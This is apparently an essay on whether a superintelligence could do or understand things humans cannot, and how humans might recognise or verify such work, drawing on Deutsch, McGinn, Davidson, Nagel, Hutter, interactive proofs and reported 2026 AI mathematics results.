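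The distance differs between tasks. It is zero for noughts and crosses, at least for adults who pay attention. In Go it turned out to be large, although generations of professionals had devoted their lives to the game and had no way to see how much they were missing. Software security looks more like Go. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, each of which could give an ordinary user greater control over a computer. Programmers had been reading and repairing that code for decades. In forecasting, the measured gap between the best people and the best machines is small so far, and it is unclear whether either is near the limit.

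Even when nobody knows where the limit is, we can look for room for improvement, for example by testing whether pooling people's answers helps. Suppose an event has a 40% chance, and two forecasters say 20% and 60%. Each has an avoidable error of 0.04 by the Brier formula, while their average is exactly right. If a group's average reliably beats its members, those members must have been below the limit. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for this by making their comparison with teams, but the same test can also show whether combining teams helps.

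If systems built in quite different ways all level off at the same score, and extra computing power and better data no longer help any of them, the task itself probably sets the limit. A plateau that appears with only one method may be due to that method.

A commenter on the LessWrong pinball post observes that the best human player would win nearly every competition if she never became tired, distracted or ill. A machine free of those weaknesses could outperform people without overcoming any physical limits.

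*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* discusses whether humanity has already found most of the world's predictable patterns, leaving only chaos. Anyone who argues that it has must also explain why human science should soon stop making discoveries, which few people expect. Some future discoveries will require new experiments. But many will probably come from evidence that people already have and have not yet understood, and a more capable mind could make those discoveries today.

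## Whether a superintelligence could do tasks that humans cannot

A machine that made fifty years' worth of discoveries in one year would be far ahead of people, but people could eventually have made the same discoveries. Writers who say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to ants usually mean something stronger, that it could do some tasks people could never do. Whether such tasks exist depends a great deal on which of at least four senses of "cannot" is meant.

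### Four senses of "cannot"

Some tasks are not computable, such as determining for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. A superintelligence running on a computer would fail at these tasks just as people do, so they don't distinguish it from humans.

Other tasks are computable but take more time or memory than anyone has. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) mentions computing the 10^(10^10)th digit of π as an open problem that anyone can pose. Known methods would eventually produce the digit, but its position is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no machine will compute it with those methods.

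"Cannot" often means "cannot without tools". Hardly anyone can multiply two fifty-digit numbers in their head, but the calculation takes an afternoon with pencil and paper and no noticeable time with a computer.

Finally, people may be able to get a result without understanding it. Someone can find the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰⁰ by multiplying by seven 999 times and keeping only the last digit each time. Someone else may notice that 7⁴ is 2,401, so multiplying by four more sevens keeps the last digit at 1. Since 1,000 is a multiple of four, the answer is 1. Both get the right digit, but the second person can also say straight away that 7¹⁰⁰¹ ends in 7, and why.

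| Task | Computable? | One person with pencil and paper, in a lifetime? | People with today's computers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say of every program whether it stops | No | No | No |
| Find the 10^(10^10)th digit of π | Yes | No | No |
| Carry out a computation of 10²⁰ steps | Yes | No | Yes, in minutes |
| Multiply two fifty-digit numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tools and deadlines are part of an agent's environment, so the claim that humans cannot do a task is incomplete unless it specifies what tools and how much time they have, just as the claim that a system is very capable is incomplete without a goal.

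### Deutsch's answer to Rees

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that humans can't understand some ideas, whatever tools we have. As the physicist David Deutsch reports it, Rees argues by analogy with apes, which can't comprehend quantum mechanics even though we can. Extraterrestrials might likewise comprehend something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, because their brains have hardware adapted to those concepts. On this view, adding more hardware to our own brains would not help.

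Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, rejects this. Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, contains his reasons, which come to roughly this:

1. A brain is a universal computer. It can run any program, apart from limits on its speed and memory.
2. Technology can add both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
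3. Special hardware makes no further difference. Whatever part of a brain supplies mathematical insight, or love, communicates with the rest through electrical and chemical signals, and a device that computed the same signals could replace it.
4. People are universal explainers, meaning that their way of forming explanations has no built-in limit on what it can explain.
5. Therefore nothing that any mind could explain is closed to people.

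Anyone who accepts that thinking is computation, as Pinker and Aaronson both do, has little reason to dispute the claims about hardware. But even very simple systems can be universal computers. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, is one, and nobody expects it to produce a theory like quantum mechanics. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which concerns the mind's software.

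Deutsch guesses that someone could give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. An ape has less memory than a person, but people use only a little of theirs at a time. Deutsch, for example, doesn't use his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano while he talks. If he is right, apes aren't permanently unable to understand quantum mechanics, and Rees's analogy starts from a false premise. But an ape that would need its brain rewired to understand quantum mechanics doesn't understand it now, and people who would need comparable surgery to follow a superintelligence's physics would be in the same position.

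Deutsch's answer has to be that people, unlike apes, already have the right software. Patel challenged this by saying that 21–24% of Americans fall into the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which includes being unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thought they could in principle, and that the obstacle for so large a group had to be what they had learned and what they wanted to learn. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to go through learning it.

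Patel objected that the IQs of identical twins correlate at 0.8 even when different families adopt them, which looks more like a difference in hardware. Deutsch replied that some unmeasured factor could produce the correlation, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. This is possible, but he offered no evidence. The twin studies don't refute him either, because they measure how people differ after an ordinary upbringing, and his claim is about what each person could grasp with unlimited time and help. The studies matter more for what people can learn in practice, since someone who would need three hundred years to learn quantum computing won't live long enough to do it.

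Patel and Deutsch also disagreed over whether creativity comes in degrees. Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do so. If that is a limited form of creativity, ours might also be limited, only less so. Deutsch attributed the cat's success to an extremely sophisticated program in its genes, like the one that lets a wolf chase a rabbit between trees it has never seen. Telling a story round a campfire takes much less sophisticated programming, he said, but it is creative, and no animal does it.

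Written numbers show what an all-or-nothing threshold might look like. Once a notation can express every whole number, no other notation can express more of them. But it is universal only for whole numbers, and cannot write the square root of two exactly until someone adds a symbol. People did add one, and Deutsch is encouraged by such additions. He and Rees disagree about whether people can always add the next symbol, and universal hardware doesn't settle that question.

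### A computation of 10²⁰ steps, by hand

Suppose a computation takes 10²⁰ steps, each simple enough for a person with a pencil to do in a second. A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second finishes in under two minutes. One person who never slept would need about 3 trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe. If all 8 billion people on earth shared the work perfectly, they would need about 400 years.

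Many computations can't be fully divided among people working in parallel. Suppose a computation has 10²⁰ steps, and one step in a million belongs to a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. At one step per second, the chain's 10¹⁴ steps would take about 3 million years, however many people helped.

People also make mistakes. If they get one step in a thousand wrong, the computation will contain 10¹⁷ errors. Repetition can fix this, as long as the mistakes are independent. If seventeen people do every step and the majority's answer is used, there is only about one chance in 400 that any error survives in the whole computation. But this repetition increases the time needed from 400 years to about 6,700.

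Even if people can run any program, it doesn't follow that they can do everything a superintelligence can within a time limit. Deutsch concedes that there are many versions of the travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) that we could not solve in the age of the universe.

Bostrom uses the term "quality superintelligence" for a mind that can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. In a note to *Superintelligence*, he allows that people can, in one sense, do every computable task, because they can carry out the steps of any program very slowly. In that sense, a quality superintelligence seems to differ from people only in speed.

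With thirty cities there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips. The supercomputer would need about 140,000 years to try them all, even at one trip per step. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a better method. When two partial routes have the same start, the same finish and the same cities in between, the method keeps only the shorter one, because the longer one cannot be part of the best round trip. This reduces the work to about 10¹² steps. The supercomputer would take a millionth of a second to do them, and 8 billion people with pencils would take two minutes if they could share the work perfectly and keep track of the partial results.

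People with the good method would therefore beat the supercomputer without it. A faster machine shortens every task by the same factor, whereas a better method may make one hopeless task easy and leave most others unchanged. This difference is a reasonable way to understand quality. People can run any program they are given, but universality does not guarantee that they would have found it themselves.

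### Getting the answer without understanding it

Even if people worked through all 10²⁰ steps and reached an answer, none of them might understand it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but uses a rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to send out in response to those he receives. His replies convince Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language, but he doesn't understand the conversation. Searle argued that running a program is therefore not enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does understand Chinese. On both views, the man himself does not, and the same goes for a worker who does one step in a computation shared by billions.

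Mathematics already has a computer-generated proof too long for a person to read. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue gives the same colour to some three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured to avoid this. The proof fills 200 terabytes, which would take a person reading twenty characters a second about 300,000 years. People produced it with tools, and they understand how the program split the problem into cases. But the proof does little to explain why the colouring first fails at 7,825, beyond showing that every case fails.

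*From Solving to “Digesting”*, a Nautilus article by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, describes mathematics as understanding why proofs work and then extending them to new contexts. By that standard, other people can test someone's understanding by changing the problem slightly, as with 7¹⁰⁰¹, and seeing whether the person can still answer.

A machine may need abstractions less than people do. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, who notes that people take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much their brains process, so to communicate at all they have to compress what they know into deep models and abstractions. A computer with much faster input and output might not need these, or might form quite different ones. It could then do a task well without relying on any compact idea that people could learn. Genewein and colleagues reply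 that training on human data seems to give models some grasp of human abstractions, though they think it is unclear whether this is enough.

Deutsch would say that people could merge the extra memory and speed with their own brains, and would then understand the result themselves. Perhaps they could, but nobody has a brain implant that does this yet, while an AI system can use a faster computer as soon as someone builds it. Genewein and colleagues expect faster computers to help people too, but to benefit AI disproportionately. The gap could then keep widening for as long as people think with ordinary brains, even if technology could close it in principle.

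### Ideas that a mind cannot form

The philosopher Colin McGinn denies that more speed and memory would always be enough for understanding. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if the ways that mind forms concepts cannot lead it to understand the theory. A monkey can understand some things that a rat cannot, and McGinn sees no reason why humans should be able to understand everything.

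McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We know our consciousness through introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain, and the senses present the brain only as an object in space, where we don't perceive consciousness. McGinn argues that each source yields only concepts of its own kind, so neither can supply the concept that would link the brain to consciousness. The link might be natural, and a mind built differently might find it easy to understand. If he is right, a human mind would not understand it even if it ran a million times faster.

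Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that a monkey is not baffled by electrons, because it can't even understand the question, whereas people understand questions about consciousness well enough to be baffled by them. This weakens the comparison with animals but doesn't refute it, because people can ask questions they can't answer. For example, people can understand the problem of determining which programs eventually stop, but no one can solve it in general. Dennett's objection also doesn't cover questions that people have never managed to ask.

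A better objection is that McGinn underestimates how far people can reason beyond what they perceive. Nobody has seen a four-dimensional curved spacetime, but Einstein's theory describes one, because mathematics lets people reason precisely about things they can't picture. McGinn would have to show that this method can't explain consciousness. His strongest evidence is the lack of progress so far, but one would expect the same if the problem were merely very hard.

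McGinn and Deutsch might both be partly right. An idea might be within reach of the human way of thinking but take two hundred years to learn. Humans could understand it by Deutsch's standard, but no one has ever lived long enough to do so.

### Which tools people may use

Whether a superintelligence could do tasks that humans cannot depends on which tools the humans may use. People allowed any tool could build a superintelligence and give it the task, while a pocket calculator can already do things that people without tools cannot. Genewein and colleagues avoid both extremes by choosing as their standard tens of thousands of experts with ten years and the technology of 2010.

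That standard is hard to apply to mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, has been open for more than 160 years, but no one has ever put twenty thousand mathematicians to work on it for a decade. Its history is a record of what the usual small number of mathematicians achieved alongside other work, and is weaker evidence of what a larger effort could have achieved.

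### The four-dimensional sphere

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which topologists had failed to settle for decades. The conjecture concerns the four-dimensional sphere. The surface of an ordinary ball is a two-dimensional sphere, because two coordinates fix a position on it, and the four-dimensional sphere is the corresponding surface in five-dimensional space.

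GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains two ways in which spaces can be the same. They are topologically the same if their points can be paired off continuously in both directions, so that nothing tears. They are smoothly the same if some pairing is also smooth in both directions. The function *y* = *x*³ pairs off the points of two lines continuously, but it isn't smooth in both directions because its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero. The lines are still smoothly the same, because the pairing *y* = *x* is smooth in both directions.

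The conjecture was that every space that is topologically a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly one. A single exception, called an *exotic* sphere, is enough to refute it, but proving that a space is exotic requires ruling out every possible smooth pairing between it and the standard sphere. The model's main paper does this with an *invariant*, a mathematical object that is the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. Its invariant, derived from Khovanov homology, differs between the new spaces and the standard sphere, which rules out all smooth pairings at once. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified a separate proof that uses a different method.

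The main paper runs to 177 pages, and there are five others. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) notes that even experts cannot picture an exotic four-dimensional sphere. People can still understand the subject without picturing its objects. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, and Michael Freedman settled the topological half of the four-dimensional problem in 1982. Simon Donaldson's work then led to the discovery that ordinary flat four-dimensional space has exotic versions.

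The disproof draws on this tradition. Mikhail Khovanov devised his homology in the 1990s. 72news.ru reports that Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford told Nature the proof contains new ideas and rests partly on his own work. It also reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had obtained similar results and decided not to publish them. People had not found the sphere, but they had supplied the question and many of the tools.

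### Thirty-two problems in six months

A single famous result could be luck, so djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked for a broader pattern by ranking open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, some by AI systems and others by people who relied heavily on them. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

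Counting mentions measures how much attention a problem gets, not how hard it is. A modest conjecture on which many other results depend may rank above a much deeper one that few people work on. Attention is still useful to measure here, since it makes it unlikely that these problems were open only because nobody had tried them.

The AI systems were also probably not just good at searching for counterexamples, which might take patience more than ideas. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21%, among the 372 problems on which OpenAI released results in October.

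OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get those results. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that each problem took, on average, computing power equivalent to about three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. The company has not said which problems the model failed to solve. About 3,600 problems therefore remain unsolved by both humans and this model, but that does not show that machines will never solve them.

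The same caution applies to people. From 1992 to 2025 they resolved fewer than 32 of the leading problems, or less than one a year. The recent pace is equivalent to 64 a year, nearly seventy times as fast. This difference in rate doesn't show whether people could eventually have resolved the 32 recent problems themselves. At the old pace they might have finished some time after 2060, or they might have resolved the easier half and got stuck.

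### Could not, or had not yet

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 proposal about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematicians who checked the proof thought people had missed it for two reasons. Most experts agreed with Erdős and had put more effort into proving the conjecture than into refuting it. The few who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to persist with a long and tedious construction that gave no early hint of success. The model's patience and focus impressed the mathematicians.

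People could use the model's idea once they had seen it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Will Sawin improved on the model's arrangement of points, and that within a week other researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. Finding the arrangement therefore looks like a task that people had not yet done, rather than one they cannot do, as quantum mechanics is for apes.

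Other results reuse human ideas in places where nobody had thought to try them. Roman Sauer, a mathematician featured in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick that replaces one kind of space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found the trick, along with two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". After AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem's official description, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose work had laid the groundwork.

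The Riemann hypothesis comes closest to a direct comparison between humans and AI. Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. On the same day, Alessandro Maria Masullo was reported to have written a 900-page draft proof without AI. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that, by Masullo's own account, the manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems, so it does not settle whether humans could have proved the hypothesis unaided. The successful proof was also partly human work. Alpöge says that he steered it towards the right analogy with a simpler setting, after which Claude far outpaced him.

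That proof also shows that work that at first seems incomprehensible may not be. It was originally 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Someone who read a line a second for sixteen hours a day would need about ten months to read it. Others soon compressed it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, which the same reader could finish in less than a day and a half. Some of the world's best mathematicians are beginning to understand it, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

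There is also evidence on the other side. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article based on a Guardian report, Geordie Williamson contrasts two of Alpöge's results. In July, after a weekend's work with AI, Alpöge produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians quickly understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later there was huge progress on Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. But there was no indication of how anyone, or anything, had achieved it.

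Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says in the same article that the AI proofs she has examined obscure their own ideas. She attributes this to developers training the models to find answers rather than to help people understand them. If Kra is right, the obscurity comes from how the proofs are presented, and different training could remove much of it. But her explanation may not apply to other AI proofs, some of which may contain no simple idea.

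The best available test of whether people understand an idea is probably whether they can put it to new use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them. People found a new use for the unit distance technique within a week. If they still couldn't do so for another technique after thirty years of serious effort, while machines went on applying it to one problem after another, McGinn's kind of closure would begin to look like the better explanation.

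Another sign would be a proof that is too long for a person to read and can't be shortened. At a line a second for sixteen hours a day, a person could read about 1.3 billion lines in sixty years. In any given system of axioms, some theorems with short statements have no proof that brief. Otherwise there would be a computable limit on the length of proofs, and a program could determine whether any statement was provable by checking every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. A machine could work with a proof of a trillion lines, so there are very likely theorems that machines can prove and people can't follow line by line. Nobody knows whether any of these is a theorem that people care about, and a new axiom might make some of the proofs short enough to read.

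An experiment could measure the difference in rate more directly. Suppose a company had machine solutions to a hundred well-known problems and kept a random half of the solutions sealed for twenty years, while a large group of mathematicians worked on those fifty problems without AI. At the old pace of just under one a year for every hundred problems, they would solve about nine. If they solved none, that would suggest the machine had been finding solutions that people don't find, though not that people never would. The experiment would be hard to run, because the mathematicians would have to give up their best tools for two decades and everyone else would have to refrain from publishing solutions in the meantime.

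Rees imagined physics beyond quantum mechanics that other minds could grasp and ours could not. Machines have not yet produced an example of such physics. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and failed.

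## Whether humans could recognise an intelligence far above their own

If a machine produced a correct theory of quantum gravity that no physicist could follow, people would need some way to tell the theory from nonsense. They would have the same problem with the machine itself, because its behaviour might look like a fault. Hutter expects a similar problem for people who watch from outside while machine intelligence grows very fast.

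### What outsiders would see

Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs, the insiders, living in a simulated world while ordinary people, the outsiders, watch. The insiders design better computers, robots build them, and the insiders use the extra speed to design even better ones. For a while the outsiders can record events and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further behind until their recording equipment can't keep up. They can still take coarse physical measurements, but Hutter doubts that they would connect these with intelligence any more.

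The insiders could slow down and explain themselves at a pace people can follow. Hutter thinks this would help only for a time, because a human brain has limited capacity. People could attach computers to their brains, but the artificial part would soon do nearly all the thinking.

Hutter also has a mathematical reason to expect noise. Compression helps programs by saving memory and revealing regularities. It leaves out whatever a reader could have predicted. In English, for example, a "u" nearly always follows a "q", so a program can drop the "u" and restore it later. Once a program has removed every regularity, the remaining data looks like a series of coin tosses. A society that stored all its information this way might therefore look more random as it became more intelligent.

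This is true of files, but it is less convincing for everything else the insiders do. In Hutter's story, robots in the outside world keep producing better computers. Outsiders could switch one on and see that it works, even if they couldn't read any of the messages that went into its design. They would be unable to tell the insiders' intelligence from noise only if the insiders had no effects on the world that people could test.

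The insiders might not notice any growth either. If their thoughts and surroundings speed up by the same factor, nothing changes from their point of view. Hutter asks in what sense intelligence would then have exploded, and compares this to asking whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it.

The comparison leaves open whether a vast intelligence would exist without people recognising it, or whether there would be no intelligence to recognise. Hutter's preferred measure, universal intelligence, counts against the second possibility, because an agent has its score whether or not anyone perceives it. Hutter doubts that people could recognise such an intelligence, but he allows an exception. If intelligence has an upper limit and people are not far below it, outsiders could follow the slow-motion recordings for as long as they could make them. He thinks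 it unlikely that people are that close to the limit.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The best-known argument that there would be nothing to tell comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Davidson was writing about people. Some linguists and historians of science had suggested that other cultures or periods might have thought in ways that nobody could translate into ours. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of this idea when the failure of translation is complete:

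1. A way of thinking wholly unlike ours would have to show itself in a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To count as a way of thinking about the world, it would have to get much of the world right, so many of the sentences its speakers accept would have to be true.
3. We have no idea what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translating it. An English speaker explains the truth of "Schnee ist weiss" by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is the translation.
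4. Therefore "mostly true but untranslatable" describes nothing that we can understand.

Davidson also argued that partial failure has limits. To interpret a stranger, we have to work out what she believes and what her words mean at the same time, and we can do this only by assuming that she is right about most things. In his example, a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a slightly different kind of sailing boat. We may well conclude that he uses the word "yawl" differently, because we assume that he can see what is in front of him. If we dropped all such assumptions, we would have no reason to treat his noises as speech.

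Davidson considered a way round this. Perhaps we could translate the language of Saturn, and the Saturnians could translate the language of Pluto, although nobody on Earth could translate Plutonian directly. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If what they told us about Plutonian made no sense, we might have mistranslated the Saturnian word for "translate". An engineer would have the same doubt if a machine she understood reported that it understood a stronger machine, but she could not make sense of the details. She could at least test the report by asking the weaker machine to predict what the stronger one will do next and counting how often it is right.

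### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel (1986) replied in *The View from Nowhere* that reality may extend beyond anything we could ever conceive. He asks us to imagine a world in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. These people would have a language and know many truths, but they would never understand general relativity. One of them wonders whether there are things about the world that nobody like him could grasp. Another objects, as Davidson might, that this thought makes no sense. We know that the objector is wrong, and there could likewise be beings who understand things we never could.

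We can understand that there may be facts we can't conceive of without having an example of one, just as the nine-year-olds can understand that there may be facts beyond them without understanding relativity. The general idea of "everything there is" already covers things we have no specific idea of.

Davidson has a partial defence. The nine-year-olds could talk to a physicist about dinner and the weather, so their language would overlap a good deal with hers. Nagel's example shows that a mind may be unable to understand some facts, but it doesn't describe a wholly untranslatable language. Both philosophers could therefore be right about their strongest cases. Perhaps there are truths that no human could understand, and anything we could identify as a speaker would share many ordinary beliefs with us.

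Davidson and Nagel disagree about whether a wholly untranslatable language could exist. Even if we could never have evidence that some activity was thought, it doesn't follow that it wasn't. Davidson needs his claim about truth to draw that conclusion, and Nagel would reject that claim because he thinks what exists doesn't depend on what we could come to understand.

### A machine whose plans work

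Suppose a hospital uses a machine to design treatments for a disease that used to kill nine patients in ten. The machine gives clear instructions on drugs and doses, and nine in ten patients now recover. When the doctors ask for its reasons, it produces a million pages in a notation that nobody can translate.

Davidson's argument gives the doctors grounds to doubt that the notation is a language. It might be a by-product, like the heat from an engine. They could test this by altering some pages and seeing whether the treatments get worse. Nagel's reply gives them reason not to assume the pages are meaningless just because the notation is unintelligible to them. The doctors can tell that the machine is better than they are at curing the disease without settling any of this, because they can state the goal and count the patients who recover.

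The doctors also understand more of the machine than one would guess from the notation, because they know what its instructions refer to and what the treatments are for.

Suppose instead that a machine does nothing but move grains of sand around, by a standard no human could grasp. Davidson's argument is strong here, because people would have no reason to call the machine intelligent rather than broken. Nagel could say that it might still be intelligent. But it would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires outperforming people in the domains that interest them. Bostrom's definition thus excludes minds that have nothing in common with ours. This supports the concept's coherence if "coherent" means roughly "recognisable", as it does for Aaronson, though it doesn't guarantee that people could recognise every superintelligence in practice.

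### Checking an answer that one could not have found

One argument for pessimism comes from the theory of computation. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that simple kinds of machine cannot recognise some patterns that more complex kinds can. For example, a machine with a fixed amount of memory can't always check whether a formula's brackets match, because the formula may have more open brackets than the machine can count. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and the paper compares them with a machine that could hold a trillion.

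A person with a pencil can do the bracket test, though, by crossing out matching pairs until none remain. More importantly, checking someone else's solution often takes far less work than finding it. To factor 8,051 by hand, one might divide by 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on through the primes, and succeed on the twenty-second attempt, with 83. Anyone told that the answer is 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

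The gap between checking an answer and finding it widens as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by hand takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, or 25 hours at one per second, plus the additions. Recovering those primes from their product by hand would take far longer than a lifetime by any known method. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check in this way NP. Most of them believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

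People can also accept a machine-checked proof or tell who won a game without understanding why the winning idea worked. A proof-checking program applies fixed rules to each line and needs no insight, so someone who trusts the program can accept a proof she could never have written. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can see who has been checkmated.

Games also show how people could notice growth far above their own level, which Hutter thought they would miss. Suppose one chess program is rated 3700, like Stockfish, and a new one is rated 4100. Against a human at Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the older program would lose about nine points in a thousand games and the newer one about one, so a spectator would see little difference between them. But if the programs played each other, the newer one should score about 91% of the points, and a short match would usually reveal the difference.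 People can follow such progress as long as the machines compete at something with a clear result.

### What questions can reveal to a weak checker

Some claims have no short solution to inspect. For example, winning one game of chess doesn't show that White can always force a win, and finding a short round trip doesn't show that no other is shorter. In the 1980s, computer scientists including Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied *interactive proofs*, in which a checker of limited ability questions a much more powerful machine, choosing some of the questions at random.

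In a common illustration, Ann is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to her. Ben tells her that one is red and the other green. Ann puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ben whether she swapped them. He can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if they don't, he has to guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. If he is right every time, Ann can be practically certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

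A similar method works for enormous calculations. Suppose a machine claims to know what a formula adds up to when each of its variables takes the values 0 and 1 in every combination. With a hundred variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many for the checker to go through. The *sum-check protocol* needs only a hundred short rounds. Two variables are enough to see how it works. Take the formula

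g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy

Its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9.

- The machine claims that the total is 9. The checker asks it to add up the two values of y but leave x as a letter, and it sends 7x + 1.
- The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 and 8, which do add up to 9.
- She picks a random number for x, say 5. The machine's formula gives 36, so g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) should add up to 36.
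- She asks for g(5, y), and the machine sends 16y + 10. With y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
- She picks a random number for y, say 3. The machine's formula gives 58. She now puts x = 5 and y = 3 into the original formula herself, and also gets 58.

If the machine falsely claims a total of 10, it has to send a false first formula, such as 8x + 1, whose values 1 and 9 add up to 10. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so a random x will almost certainly expose the difference. At x = 5, the false formula gives 41 instead of the correct 36. The machine then has to defend 41 with another false formula, and the checker's own calculation at the end will almost certainly contradict it. If she picks each x from a million numbers, the machine has at most a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection in each round. With a hundred variables of this simple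 kind, its total chance is at most one in 10,000, and a larger choice of numbers reduces it further.

In 1990 Adi Shamir built on this protocol to prove that a checker with coins and a reasonable amount of time can confirm the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solving takes. One such problem is whether White can force a win within a set number of moves, even on a chessboard much larger than usual.

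These methods work only if the question is stated exactly and the checker can do the last calculation herself. They also give her confidence without understanding, as when Ann learns that the balls differ but not what red looks like.

### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, covering the 372 mathematical problems or groups of results discussed earlier. Only some of the answers came with an easy way to check them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the repository included proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language, for about 42% of the main results.

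OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised fourteen others. It said it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. In either case, one reader can point out such an error and any other competent reader can confirm it.

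Readers found the rest hard to follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a formal check.

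Bauerschmidt's reaction is a small-scale version of what Hutter feared. A reader with only the text may dismiss correct mathematics because it looks like rubbish. A formal check removes that danger because its result doesn't depend on the paper's style or the sender's reputation. But Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that mathematicians still have to judge a proof's assumptions and significance, and whether anyone else can follow the reasoning and build on it.

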